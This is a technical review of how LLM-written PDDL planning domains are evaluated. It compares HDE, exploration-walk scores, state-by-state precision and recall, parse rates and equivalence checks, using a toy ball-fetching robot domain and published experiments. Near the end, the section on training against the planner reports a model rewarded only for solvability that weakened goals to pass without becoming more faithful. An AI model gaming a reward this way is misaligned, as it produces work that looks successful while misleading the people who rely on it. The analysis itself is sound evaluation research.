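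HDE also requires the two domains to have matching action names and to share every predicate in the initial states and goals, or the problem files won't work with both domains. Oswald and colleagues gave the models all the predicates from the reference domain. The 2026 version of the test is less strict, because models may invent predicates that the problem files don't use.

That freedom has its own risk. Suppose the reference has no predicate "free", but a model adds one and makes it a precondition for picking up a ball. The problem file doesn't list "free" as true at the start, so the robot can never pick anything up and the domain scores 0, even though it might work perfectly with a suitable problem file. The order of an action's parameters also matters, because a plan that contains pick(ball1,B) won't run in a domain where the room comes first.

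The planner can also limit the range of domains, because one that generates many plans may not support features such as conditional effects. The 2026 study covered only simple typed domains and told the models not to use other PDDL features. Exchanging just one plan from each domain avoids the planner's limit, since any planner that supports the domain's features can generate that plan.

For some domains that pass HDE, a proof of equivalence could rule out faults that the sampled plans missed, apart from redundant shortcuts. Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics appear in both the 2024 study and the tests of D-VAL, which took less than five seconds on each pair of domains. If D-VAL rejected a domain, however, the difference might involve only impossible states, such as one where a robot is in no room.

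### How feedback changed the 2026 scores

In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, language models wrote every action of eight domains and then revised them using feedback on failed reference plans, action landmarks or both. Some methods picked a feedback message at random, while others searched among several revisions. The evaluation used problems that were not used for feedback, with up to 100 plans per problem.

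The table gives average HDE scores as percentages. In cells with two numbers, the first is for random messages and the second is for search. The last two columns show how many of the 160 runs for each model and method had a perfect score.

| Model | No feedback | Landmarks | Failed plans | Both | Perfect runs, no feedback | Perfect runs, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 44 | 48, 51 | 47, 46 | 45, 48 | 13 | 11 to 22 |
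| GPT-5 nano | 46 | 61, 61 | 58, 65 | 61, 66 | 30 | 37 to 46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 71, 72 | 64, 68 | 67, 71 | 17 | 27 to 35 |

Every method raised the average, by 10 to 20 points for the two GPT-5 models and by 1 to 7 points for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's gain is less certain, because the published errors are about 5 points. Combining both kinds of feedback was hardly better than using the better one alone. Search helped in most cases.

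Part of the gain could come from domains that became more permissive. The search favors domains in which more of the reference plans work, and half of the HDE score measures the same thing. A model could raise that half by deleting preconditions. But permissiveness can't explain the whole gain for the GPT-5 models, because they also produced more perfect domains, in which every generated plan worked in the reference domain too.

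GPT-5 mini had the higher average score with every method, but GPT-5 nano produced more perfect domains. This can happen because the average includes partial credit, so a model whose domains are often nearly right can average higher than one whose domains are either perfect or poor. The number of perfect domains is more relevant to someone who needs a domain that works without further correction.

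With both kinds of feedback and search, GPT-5 mini produced at least one perfect domain for each of the eight reference domains. However, only 34 of its 160 runs produced a perfect domain, and the researchers needed the reference domains to identify them. A developer modelling something new has no reference and would need another way to choose among the 20 versions of each domain.

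## Comparing random action sequences with a simulator

HDE needs a reference domain from which a planner can generate plans. A developer who wants a domain for a game, a warehouse simulator or an online service usually doesn't have one, but can often try an action in that environment and see whether it is allowed. Mahdavi and colleagues base their exploration walk (EW) score on such trials. A program takes random sequences of legal actions from the environment and tries them in the generated domain, then takes random sequences of legal actions from the generated domain and tries them in the environment.

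### How the score works

An exploration walk is a random executable sequence of actions. At each step, the program finds the legal actions and picks one uniformly at random. A walk has no goal, so generating one doesn't require a planner.

Call the environment e and the generated domain g. The program draws walks from e and measures what share of them can be executed in g. It does this for each of N problems and for every length from 1 to a maximum L, and averages the results:

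m(e→g) = (1 / (N × L)) × Σⱼ Σ_T P(j, T)

Here P(j, T) is the probability that a random walk of T actions, drawn from e in problem j, is executable in g. Swapping the roles of e and g gives m(g→e). The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

EW = 2 / (1/m(e→g) + 1/m(g→e))

If the generated domain forbids sequences that the environment allows, m(e→g) falls. If it allows sequences that the environment forbids, m(g→e) falls.

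The program needs the names of the objects, the name and parameters of each action, and a yes-or-no answer on whether an action is legal. It needs the object names because a robot called Jarvis in the description may be named robot1 in the environment. It doesn't need the environment's predicates, preconditions or effects, so the language model can choose its own predicates. The program must be able to restart the environment after each walk and try illegal actions safely, which is easier in a simulator than with a real robot. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that the method could work for physical robots too, but they tested it only on environments written in PDDL.

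The harmonic mean prevents a domain from scoring well just by allowing everything. Suppose a copy of the robot domain has no preconditions. Every walk from the reference domain works in the copy, so that direction scores 1. In the ball-fetching task, the copy allows eight actions at every step, and the reference allows only one or two of them. Walks of one to three actions from the copy therefore score 0.05 when tested in the reference. An arithmetic mean would give this domain 0.53, and could never give it less than 0.5. The harmonic mean is 0.10, and it drops to 0.03 for walks of up to ten actions. HDE uses an arithmetic mean, so it doesn't prevent this problem.

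If the program could try every possible walk, a score of 1 would mean that the two domains allow exactly the same action sequences, up to length L, on the problems tested. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) similarly defines two domains as equivalent if each generates the other's traces, but its traces have no length limit and record states as well as actions. EW checks a sample of short action sequences and does not compare states.

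### Scores for the altered robot domains

The ball-fetching task is small enough to work out the scores exactly. In the reference domain, the only legal first action is move(A,B). The robot then either returns to room A or picks up the ball, with equal probability. If it picks up the ball, it either carries it to room A or drops it in room B, again with equal probability. A random three-action walk therefore has a one in four chance of ending with drop(ball1,B).

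Version A accepts all of these walks, but half of its own walks begin with pick(ball1,B) while the robot is in room A, which the reference forbids. The reference accepts all of version B's walks, but version B rejects the quarter of the reference's three-action walks that end with a drop.

| Length | Version A's walks that work in the reference | Reference walks that work in version B |
|---|---|---|
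| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Average | 11/24 | 11/12 |

Version A scores 1 in one direction and 11/24 in the other, which gives an EW score of 0.63. Version B scores 11/12 and 1, which gives 0.96. Version C correctly scores 1.

Version B's score is nearly perfect even though its robot can never deliver the ball. The fault affects only the drop action, which a walk can't reach before its third step, so with a maximum length of two the score would be exactly 1. Longer walks expose the fault more often, but only if they are likely to include a drop action. The table shows results for walks of up to ten actions, first in the same two rooms and then in a building with ten rooms. The last row is for a copy of the robot domain that allows moving from a room to itself.

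| Domain | Two rooms, lengths 1 to 3 | Two rooms, lengths 1 to 10 | Ten rooms, lengths 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Version B | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Version C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same-room moves allowed | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

In the ten-room building, random actions mostly move the robot between rooms. Only about 3 percent of ten-action walks put the ball down, so version B again scores nearly full marks. Version A scores lower because its robot can pick up the ball from any room, and a random walk soon does so. A solvability check has the opposite weakness, since it passes version A and fails version B.

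EW can still detect many faults. With enough walks of up to three actions on the ball-fetching task, it would score nine of the 15 copies of the robot domain that are each missing one term below 1. With walks of up to six actions, it would score 13 below 1, as many as HDE detects by comparing 100 plans from each domain. Both miss the same two copies because the task has only one ball.

### The experiment with GPT-4

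Mahdavi and colleagues used EW to guide a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as it wrote domains for ten environments. Nine came from existing collections, and the tenth was a modified version of Grippers, in which robots use their two grippers to move balls between rooms. GPT-4 received the object names, the action signatures, and a description of the domain and the task. It wrote a problem file first, then a domain to go with it.

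After each attempt, GPT-4 received a failed walk, up to the first illegal action, and a description of the state at that point. In Termes, where a robot builds structures out of blocks, one message listed 16 actions. The generated domain had rejected the last one, which moved the robot up onto a higher block. GPT-4 corrected the action's precondition, which had compared the two heights in the wrong order, and the resulting domain was right.

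The single-chain method wrote one problem file and revised one domain for up to four rounds. The tree-search method wrote five problem files, generated ten versions of the domain per round for each file, and kept the version with the highest EW score. Each method ran four times. The table gives the highest score from the four runs, so the two numbers in a pair may come from different runs. Each environment had ten tasks, and the walks had up to ten actions.

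| Environment | Single chain: tasks solved (%), EW | Tree search: tasks solved (%), EW |
|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0, 0.93 | 0, 1.00 |
| Childsnack | 0, 0.57 | 0, 1.00 |
| Driverlog | 0, 0.05 | 0, 0.05 |
| Floortile | 0, 0.07 | 90, 0.94 |
| Grippers | 10, 0.39 | 100, 1.00 |
| Modified Grippers | 30, 0.35 | 70, 0.72 |
| Hiking | 0, 1.00 | 100, 1.00 |
| Miconic | 100, 0.84 | 100, 0.85 |
| Movie | 100, 0.07 | 100, 0.85 |
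| Termes | 100, 1.00 | 100, 1.00 |
| Average | 34, 0.53 | 66, 0.84 |

When GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, reasoning step by step, it solved 29 percent of the tasks.

Taking the best of four runs makes the results look more reliable than they were. Tree search solved more than half of the tasks in seven of the ten environments, but only 17 of its 40 runs produced a correct domain, and Termes was the only environment where all four runs did. Tree search also chose from up to 200 domains per run, compared with four for the single chain. The rise from 34 to 66 percent therefore doesn't show how much EW itself contributed, since another way of choosing among 200 candidates might also have helped.

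In Grippers, the predicate "free" needs two arguments, a robot and a gripper, but GPT-4 wrote it with only the gripper. Nothing in the domain then connected a gripper to its robot, so one robot could pick up a ball with another robot's gripper. Mahdavi and colleagues blame this mistake for the single chain's failure on Grippers. EW is well suited to detecting the mistake because a random walk can easily choose the wrong gripper, and the EW score was only 0.39.

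In a separate test, they removed random terms from the original domains, as in their experiment on failed plan searches, and calculated EW for pairs of altered copies. On average, EW was lower when the two copies differed in more terms. EW therefore gives partial credit, and a language model can use it to check whether a revision helped even while no plan works. But the average is a poor guide to any one domain. Versions A, B and C each differ from the original by one term, yet they score 0.63, 0.96 and 1.

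### When EW and solved tasks disagree

Mahdavi and colleagues report that domains with higher EW scores generally solved more tasks, but the figures in the table support this only weakly. The correlation across the ten environments is 0.16 for the single chain and 0.41 for tree search. Without Driverlog, where both scores were very low, the tree search correlation would be slightly negative.

Tree search on Barman and Childsnack, and the single chain on Hiking, had a perfect EW but solved no tasks. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute failures to errors in the problem files only in environments where more than half of the tasks succeeded. This explanation covers the 10 percent of tasks that failed in Floortile and the 30 percent that failed in modified Grippers.

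Errors in the problem files could also explain the cases where every task failed. GPT-4 translated the other nine tasks using its own first problem file as a worked example, so a mistake in that file could recur in all ten. A wrong goal would be especially hard to notice, because the walks don't use goals. An error in the initial state is more likely to lower EW, since each walk in the generated domain starts from the initial state in the generated problem file.

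The fault could also lie in the domain. Suppose the robot's drop action also marked the ball as "delivered", which was the goal. If a generated domain left out that effect and no action had "delivered" as a precondition, both domains would allow the same sequences. EW would be 1 for walks of any length, but a planner using the generated domain would find no plan.

A third possibility is a fault that walks of ten actions rarely reach. Barman is about mixing drinks, and a glass that has held one drink must be cleaned before it can hold another. GPT-4 sometimes recorded only that a glass had been used, not which drink it had held. To expose this mistake, a walk would have to fill a glass, empty it and then try to refill it with a different drink. Mahdavi and colleagues give this as an example of a small simplification that can ruin a domain, but they don't say whether it caused the perfect EW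 score with no solved tasks.

The single chain's result on Movie has the opposite pattern, with every task solved but a very low EW score. The robot domain that allows same-room moves shows how this can happen. Its shortest plans don't include such moves, but random walks include them frequently. With two rooms and walks of up to ten actions, the domain scores 0.24, well below versions A and B. That score is too low for someone who only wants plans for these tasks, but it is more appropriate if other software will use the domain to predict which actions are possible.

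### Choosing and reporting with the same score

Mahdavi and colleagues used tree search to pick the generated domain with the highest EW score, and then reported its EW score. Part of the rise from 0.53 to 0.84 was therefore to be expected. They chose the domains using one problem per environment and reported the scores for all ten, which guards against a lucky sample of walks. This doesn't help with faults that random walks miss in every problem, such as a missing effect that matters only for the goal.

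The share of solved tasks also rose, from 34 to 66 percent. This is a more independent check, but not a completely separate one, because when a candidate reached a perfect EW score, the system ran a planner on the one problem used for selection and stopped early if the plan worked in the environment. The other nine tasks affected the choice of domain only because the researchers then reported the best of the four runs.

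A higher EW score may not always mean a more useful domain. In a further variant, GPT-4 drafted a domain before writing the problem file, so that it could choose suitable predicates. This variant had the highest average EW score, 0.85, but solved 60 percent of the tasks, fewer than plain tree search. Most of the difference comes from Floortile, where the share of solved tasks fell from 90 percent to zero. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. In Barman and Childsnack, tree search raised EW to 1.00 without solving any tasks. Mahdavi and colleagues see rising scores in these environments as a sign of progress, which is reasonable if the remaining faults are in the problem files.

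EW has an advantage over solvability for a system that revises domains, because deleting a needed precondition usually lowers the EW score. Computing EW also takes little computation compared with running the language model. Scoring one domain on one problem took less than two minutes on a 64-core server. The formula gives no score to a domain in which no first action is possible, so the system rates such domains −1. It rates invalid revisions lower still, down to −5 when GPT-4 changed nothing.

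### Comparing domains state by state

Research on action-model learning, in which a program derives a domain from recorded actions, offers a way to test steps that random walks rarely reach. Instead of following a sequence from the start, the program takes a set of test states and asks in each one which actions are legal and what they would change. Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (2025), call this predictive power. For each action, they calculate

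precision = states where both the domain and the environment allow the action / states where the domain allows it

recall = states where both allow it / states where the environment allows it

The domain's precision and recall are the averages over its actions. If the domain never allows a particular action, that action's precision counts as 1 and its recall as 0.

In the two-room task, the reference domain has six reachable states, because the robot can be in either room and the ball can be in room A, in room B or in the gripper. Version A allows picking up the ball in four of these states, but the reference allows it in only two. The pick action therefore has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Version B never allows a drop, so that action has a recall of 0. The averages are as follows:

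| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Version B's fault now shows up because the test states include the robot carrying the ball. The same domain scored 0.96 on EW with short walks. The two numbers also show whether the domain is over-permissive or over-restrictive, which a single EW score does not show.

A second pair of scores measures effects. In each state where both the domain and the environment allow an action, the program compares the changes specified by the domain with the changes that actually occur. Version C loses nothing on either score. A domain that never marks a ball as "delivered" would have lower recall, even though EW can't detect the omission.

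Other studies apply the same idea to different kinds of domain. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers domains whose actions have conditional effects. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) covers domains with quantities, and measures the squared error in the numbers an action produces. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) combines precision and recall into one F1 score. In its tests, domains that allowed too much generally did better when there were few recorded actions to learn from, but domains that allowed too little overtook them once there were more.

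### What state-by-state scores miss

The results depend on which states the program tests. Stern and colleagues take theirs from 100 action sequences per domain, in which an agent follows a plan but takes a random action 20 percent of the time and then replans. This reaches the later steps of a task more reliably than a purely random walk. For more variety, they use both optimal planners and faster ones whose plans may not be optimal. In Barman, for example, an optimal plan refills a used glass, while another plan may clean the glass and then fill it, so the two plans may use different actions.

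In a test of four learning programs on 20 competition domains, OffLAM's learned version of the Goldminer domain had precision and recall of 1.00 for both legal actions and effects. Yet it solved none of the test problems, and every plan made with it failed. It lacked a delete effect that did not appear in the recorded actions.

Stern and colleagues explain why such failures happen. The test states come from plans made with a correct domain, but a planner using a faulty domain searches wherever the faults make the goal easier to reach, so it can end up in states that the test hardly covers. EW draws half of its walks from the generated domain, which helps, but those walks are random and, unlike a planner's search, aren't directed toward faults that make the goal easier to reach.

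Even a moderate loss of recall is hard to interpret, because a planner can easily work around some forbidden actions but needs others. SAM, a program designed never to allow an action that could fail, learned domains with perfect precision throughout. Its recall was 0.77 on Satellite, where it solved every test problem, and 0.87 on Elevators, where it solved only 10 percent. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) notes that a domain can also make false predictions and still solve its tasks, and therefore reports predictive power as well as success rates.

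The method also needs more information than EW. The documentation for AMLGym, software that calculates these scores, specifies in *Predictive power* that the domain and the environment must share the same states and actions. If a language model invents its own predicates, its domain doesn't meet this condition unless someone translates each state into those predicates. When the model receives the reference predicates in advance, as in many studies of PDDL generation, state-by-state comparison is possible and gives a more detailed result than random walks.

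*Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) relaxes one part of the condition. For each test state and action name, it compares the sets of states that the action can lead to, so the parameters don't have to match. Its method learned each domain from a random walk on one small problem and was tested on three larger ones. It learned nine of the 14 competition domains perfectly in every setting.

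### Better walks and other simulators

Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that random walks may explore too little, and suggest borrowing exploration strategies from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Researchers who learn domains from interaction have tried several alternatives. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) starts from a random reachable state and searches outwards. If a walk started with the robot carrying the ball, version B's fault could appear at the first step. The paper also includes sequences whose last action is illegal.

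*Language Models can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (2024) has a language model propose sequences that are likely to make progress towards a goal. If an action early in a sequence conflicts with the system's current estimate of the preconditions, the program replaces it with a random action that doesn't. These methods collect data for learning. If they were used to compute an EW score, the sequences would probably reach more of the important steps, but the score would no longer be comparable with scores from uniform random walks.

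EW's two-way test also works with simulators that aren't written in PDDL. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to predict what each action will do. In the game FrozenLake, for instance, this model predicted that moving right would fail because of a hole in the ice, while the generated domain allowed the move. A second model then corrected the PDDL files. Using a model as the simulator removes the need for a working environment, but if its predictions are wrong, the system may change a correct domain to match them.

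Some studies with other simulators run only the planner's actions. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used two text games in which the player sees only part of the world. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote both PDDL files and revised them when the planner or the game reported an error. It succeeded in 86 percent of trials in CoinCollector, a game about finding a coin in a set of rooms, and in 38 percent in ALFWorld, which involves household tasks. An earlier method that did not revise the files succeeded in 49 percent of trials in CoinCollector and 3 percent in ALFWorld.

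EW would be awkward to use on these games, because the player doesn't know all the objects at the start. The repair method of Gong and colleagues also needed more than a yes-or-no answer, because it depends on messages such as "door is closed" and can't rely on "nothing happened".

The simulators in *PDDLCoder* come closer to meeting EW's requirements, since the benchmark lists the objects and actions for each task. But every random walk would have to be translated into the simulator's format, as a language model already does for plans. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun and colleagues tested behaviour with HDE rather than EW. This was possible because they had written all the reference domains themselves.

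## Scores of the same domains under several measures

Each of the three altered copies of the robot domain differs from the original by one term, but their scores depend heavily on the measure. In version A the robot can pick up a ball from another room, in version B it can never put a ball down, and in version C there is an extra effect that changes nothing. Tests that need a problem file use the ball-fetching task.

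| Measure | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Solvability | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Reference-plan test | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| End-to-end success | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| ARE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 of the altered list | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Text similarity | At least 98% | At least 98% | At least 98% |
| D-VAL, after manual edits | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | Equivalent |
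| HDE, all plans must work | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Graded HDE, one plan from each domain | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| EW, walks of 1 to 3 actions | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| EW, walks of 1 to 10 actions | 0.49 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| State-by-state precision, recall | 0.83, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.67 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Parsing, ARE and text similarity do not distinguish the three versions. Solvability and the reference-plan test detect the fault in version B, but they give version A, whose plans fail, the same result as the harmless version C. End-to-end success, D-VAL and the all-or-nothing form of HDE correctly pass only version C, but they give A and B the same result, although the two have opposite faults. Component F1 also gives A and B the same result.

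Graded HDE and EW both give each version a different score, but version B scores worst under HDE and version A scores worst under EW. State-by-state comparison is the only measure in the table that also shows the direction of the fault, with low precision for A and low recall for B.

Version A passes the parsing and solvability tests, the only two of these tests that need neither a reference domain nor a simulator. A developer with neither would therefore get no warning about version A from these tests.

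### Parse rate, F1 and equivalence on ALPSBench

The generation experiment in *ALPSBench* applies several of these measures to domains that language models wrote. Tantakoun and colleagues wrote 24 new reference domains by hand, with three to ten actions each, in three difficulty tiers of eight. In the easy domains, such as Laundromat and Librarian, actions mostly follow a fixed order. The medium domains add limited resources, spatial reasoning and mutually exclusive states. The hard domains need more advanced PDDL features, such as conditional effects.

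Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, released between 2023 and 2025, wrote the actions. Each model received a summary of the domain, its types and predicates, and the name and parameters of every action. The amount of further detail varied. For an action in which a firefighter picks up debris, the signature-only description gave only the name and parameters. The one-line description added that a firefighter lifts debris at a location, and the longest also said that the location must contain debris and that the firefighter must not already be carrying any.

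The model wrote the actions in three pipelines. In the separate pipeline, it wrote each action without seeing the others. In the all-at-once pipeline, it wrote every action in a single answer. In the revising pipeline, it wrote one action at a time but could see and change its earlier actions. All three pipelines allowed up to three rounds of repair using the parser's error messages.

With one-line descriptions, these were the average parse rates across the nine models:

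| Pipeline | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 95.8 | 90.3 | 72.2 |
| All at once | 88.9 | 90.3 | 66.6 |
| Revising | 94.4 | 88.9 | 70.8 |

Far fewer domains were equivalent to the reference. Tantakoun and colleagues tested the 16 easy and medium domains with the all-or-nothing form of HDE, using two problems per domain and up to 100 plans per problem. The best results they name are all from GPT-5 mini:

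| Pipeline and description | Parse rate (%) | Text similarity (%) | Precondition F1 (%) | Effect F1 (%) | Equivalent domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising, one-line | 100 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 4 of 16 |
| Revising, signature only | 100 | 87.0 | 65.5 | 71.5 | 4 of 16 |
| All at once, signature only | 95.8 | 86.9 | 65.5 | 72.8 | 5 of 16 |

The last column covers 16 domains, while the other columns cover all 24, including the hard ones. The F1 scores may also be too low. GPT-5 mini's F1 score for parameters was about 83.3 percent in all three rows, even though the prompt supplied the parameters. Twenty perfect domains and four zeros would average 83.3 percent. With the longest descriptions, which seem to cover only the easy and medium domains, its parameter score reached 100 percent in two of the three pipelines. The lower score is therefore probably due to four hard domains that the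 scoring program couldn't read and counted as zero. If those four also scored zero for preconditions and effects, the other 20 averaged about 79 and 86 percent, respectively.

An F1 score can be near 80 percent even when only a quarter of the domains are equivalent. The easy and medium domains have about seven actions on average, and a single wrong action usually makes a domain fail the HDE test. If each action had an 82 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all seven would be right 25 percent of the time.

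The one-line summaries made little difference on either measure. Averaged over the nine models, precondition F1 with signatures alone was within 1.3 points of the score with one-line summaries in every pipeline. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that names such as "light-fire" already convey much of what an action does.

The measures differ more on the choice of pipeline. Average precondition F1 was almost the same in the separate and revising pipelines, but Tantakoun and colleagues report that the revising pipeline consistently produced more equivalent domains. This makes sense because F1 scores each action on its own, while a plan works only if one action adds the facts that the next requires. A model that sees its earlier actions can keep them consistent. But the counts of equivalent domains are small, and the highest came from the all-at-once pipeline.

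### One plan in each direction

Because the planner used for HDE doesn't support the eight hard domains, Tantakoun and colleagues tested them with a single-plan variant. They wrote four problems per domain, generated one plan with the reference and one with the generated domain, and checked each plan in the other domain. The result puts each problem in one of five classes:

| Class | Generated plan works in the reference | Reference plan works in the generated domain |
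|---|---|---|
| No plan | No plan found | Not compared |
| Incompatible | No | No |
| Over-restrictive | Yes | No |
| Over-permissive | No | Yes |
| Aligned | Yes | Yes |

On the ball-fetching task, version A would count as over-permissive and version C as aligned. Version B is over-restrictive but would count as "no plan", so the over-restrictive class contains only the milder cases, in which the planner still finds a plan that works in the reference.

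With signature-only descriptions, each model's 32 problems divide as follows:

| Model | Aligned | Over-permissive | Over-restrictive | Incompatible | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 11 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| o3-mini | 10 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 11 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
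| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Total | 58 | 58 | 3 | 61 | 108 |

When the shares in Tantakoun and colleagues' chart are converted to counts, "no plan" is much more common than over-permissive results. Among the problems with a plan, incompatible results also slightly outnumber over-permissive ones. These counts don't support the paper's statement that over-permissive is the most common discrepancy. It was the largest class of failure only for o4-mini and gpt-oss 120B, and it tied for largest for DeepSeek-R1.

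Testing each domain's plans in the other domain better supports their explanation that models leave out preconditions. The planner found a plan for 180 problems. The reference plan worked in the generated domain for 116 of them (64 percent), but the generated plan worked in the reference domain for only 61 (34 percent). Missing preconditions would produce this pattern, though missing delete effects or extra add effects could too. Excluding the unsolved problems inflates the reference plans' success rate, but the gap remains when all 288 problems are counted, at 40 percent against 21 percent.

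In the same counts, the ranking of models changes with the test. GPT-5 mini was easily the best on solvability, with a plan for 31 of its 32 problems. It succeeded end to end on only 8, behind gpt-oss 120B with 11 (34.4 percent, the highest aligned share) and o3-mini with 10.

Each model's 32 problems come from only eight domains, which makes these differences less certain than they would be with 32 independent problems. Seven of the nine "no plan" counts are multiples of four, as they would be if domains failed on all four of their problems. Many of those domains probably didn't parse, so "no plan" combines syntax errors with faults like the one in version B.

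The labels are also weak evidence about a domain as a whole. Suppose a generated robot domain has version A's pick action, and its move action wrongly requires a free gripper. The robot can then pick up distant balls but can't carry them anywhere. With a planner that returns the shortest plan, the label depends on the problem:

| Problem | Label |
|---|---|
| Robot in room A, ball in room B, goal: ball in room A | Incompatible |
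| Robot in room A, ball in room B, goal: robot holds the ball | Over-permissive |
| Robot and ball in room B, goal: robot holds the ball | Aligned |

A domain labeled over-permissive may also forbid something necessary, and "aligned" means only that two plans worked. The planner settings in this experiment didn't guarantee the shortest plan, so the planner could miss a loophole. The best aligned share on the hard domains, 34.4 percent, therefore isn't comparable with the 5 of 16 equivalent domains in the easier tiers, where up to 200 plans in each direction had to work.

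### Training a model to satisfy the planner

A measure can also stop being useful once a system optimises for it. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to write both the domain and the problem file for tasks in four domains. One version received a reward only when the planner found a plan. The full method also trained the model to predict whether the planner would succeed (the "judge" role) and to repair files that failed.

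The files were then checked against references the model never saw in training. A solvable pair of files counts as faithful if its goal, objects and actions preserve the meaning of the reference. The check includes running the plan in the reference.

| Method | Solvable (%) | Faithful (%) | Action F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no training | 35.5 | 28.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen, rewarded for solvability only | 39.8 | 25.6 | 68.2 |
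| Qwen, full method without the judge | 44.1 | 29.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen, full method | 70.8 | 66.3 | 91.8 |

The full method is best on every measure, but the other three methods rank differently on each one. Untrained GPT-4o is last of the four on solvability, second on F1 and third on faithful success.

The fairest baseline for the solvability reward is the same Qwen model without training, which produced solvable files for 34.8 percent of tasks and faithful ones for 27.1 percent when given up to six attempts. The reward raised solvability by 5 percentage points without producing more faithful files. Among the solvable files, the unfaithful share rose from 22 to 36 percent. The proof about missing preconditions predicts this bias, but the domain was only partly responsible, because in 38 percent of the unfaithful cases the model had weakened the goal, which is a fault in the problem file.

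Planner feedback did less harm when the untrained model used it only to repair its files. Solvability rose from 34.8 to 49.8 percent and faithful success from 27.1 to 37.5 percent, so the gain in faithful success was about two thirds of the gain in solvability.

The judge's predictions may help developers who have no reference. The judge was trained only to predict whether the planner would succeed, but in random pairs of one faithful file and one solvable but unfaithful file, it gave the faithful file the higher score about 89 percent of the time. The figure ranged from 94 percent on Blocksworld to 85 percent on Gripper, and Zhang and colleagues don't report it for domains outside the training set.

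### When a strict match is too strict

Comparison with a reference can also reject correct files. The clearest evidence comes from problem files, which Rosa and colleagues compared with references in two ways. The strict comparison requires the same facts but allows different object names. The equivalence check, available for Blocksworld, Gripper and Floortile, also allows different statements of the same goal.

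Two models stronger than GPT-4.1 mini, working without examples, wrote files that almost always passed the parser, planner, plan validator and language-model critic. The table counts these files as accepted:

| Problems | Model | Accepted (%) | Equivalent (%) | Strict match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, Gripper, Floortile (Planetarium) | GPT-5.5 | 100 | 93.2 | 81.4 |
| | Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 76.7 |
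| Depot, Logistics, Satellite | GPT-5.5 | 100 | Not available | 66.7 |
| | Opus 4.7 | 93.2 | Not available | 61.0 |
| Problems with time or numbers | GPT-5.5 | 98.3 | Not available | 6.7 |
| | Opus 4.7 | 93.3 | Not available | 25.0 |

In the first group, all of Opus 4.7's files were equivalent to the reference, but nearly a quarter failed the strict comparison, which can reject equivalent files.

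The second group has no equivalence check, but one result suggests a similar explanation. When the prompt included one worked example, GPT-5.5's strict matches rose from 66.7 to 98.3 percent while acceptance stayed at 100 percent. The example probably showed the model the conventions of the reference files. Opus 4.7 gained less and reached only 66.7 percent, so conventions may not explain all its mismatches. For problems with time or numbers, the gap between the two scores is so large that neither is a good estimate of how many files are correct.

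Researchers who derive domains from recorded actions ran into the same problem earlier. *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019) warns that term-by-term precision and recall can be low for a good domain that is just a reformulation of the reference. For similar reasons, *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* adds state-by-state scores, and *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* uses them instead of term-by-term scores.

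Term-by-term scores may still help estimate how much editing a domain needs. Vyas and colleagues found that generated actions shared most of their terms with the reference even when few were equivalent to it. They conclude that language models could draft actions for experts to correct. This is plausible, since an expert can fix version A by adding one precondition. But Vyas and colleagues didn't measure whether experts work faster with such drafts, and finding the missing precondition may take longer than adding it.

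There is also little evidence about which score best predicts success on new tasks. EW only weakly predicted solved tasks in Mahdavi and colleagues' experiment, as did state-by-state recall in Stern and colleagues' tests.

### Disagreements that come from the inputs

Two studies can also report different scores because their models had different tasks. These five are typical:

| Study | What the model writes | Predicates it receives | Problem files for testing |
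|---|---|---|---|
| Tantakoun and colleagues, *ALPSBench* | All actions | All | Human-written |
| Vyas and colleagues | One action | All | Taken from an earlier study |
| *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* | All actions | Some or all | Generated by a program |
| Huang and colleagues | Domain, then problem files | None | Model-written |
| Zhang and colleagues | Domain and problem file | None | Model-written |

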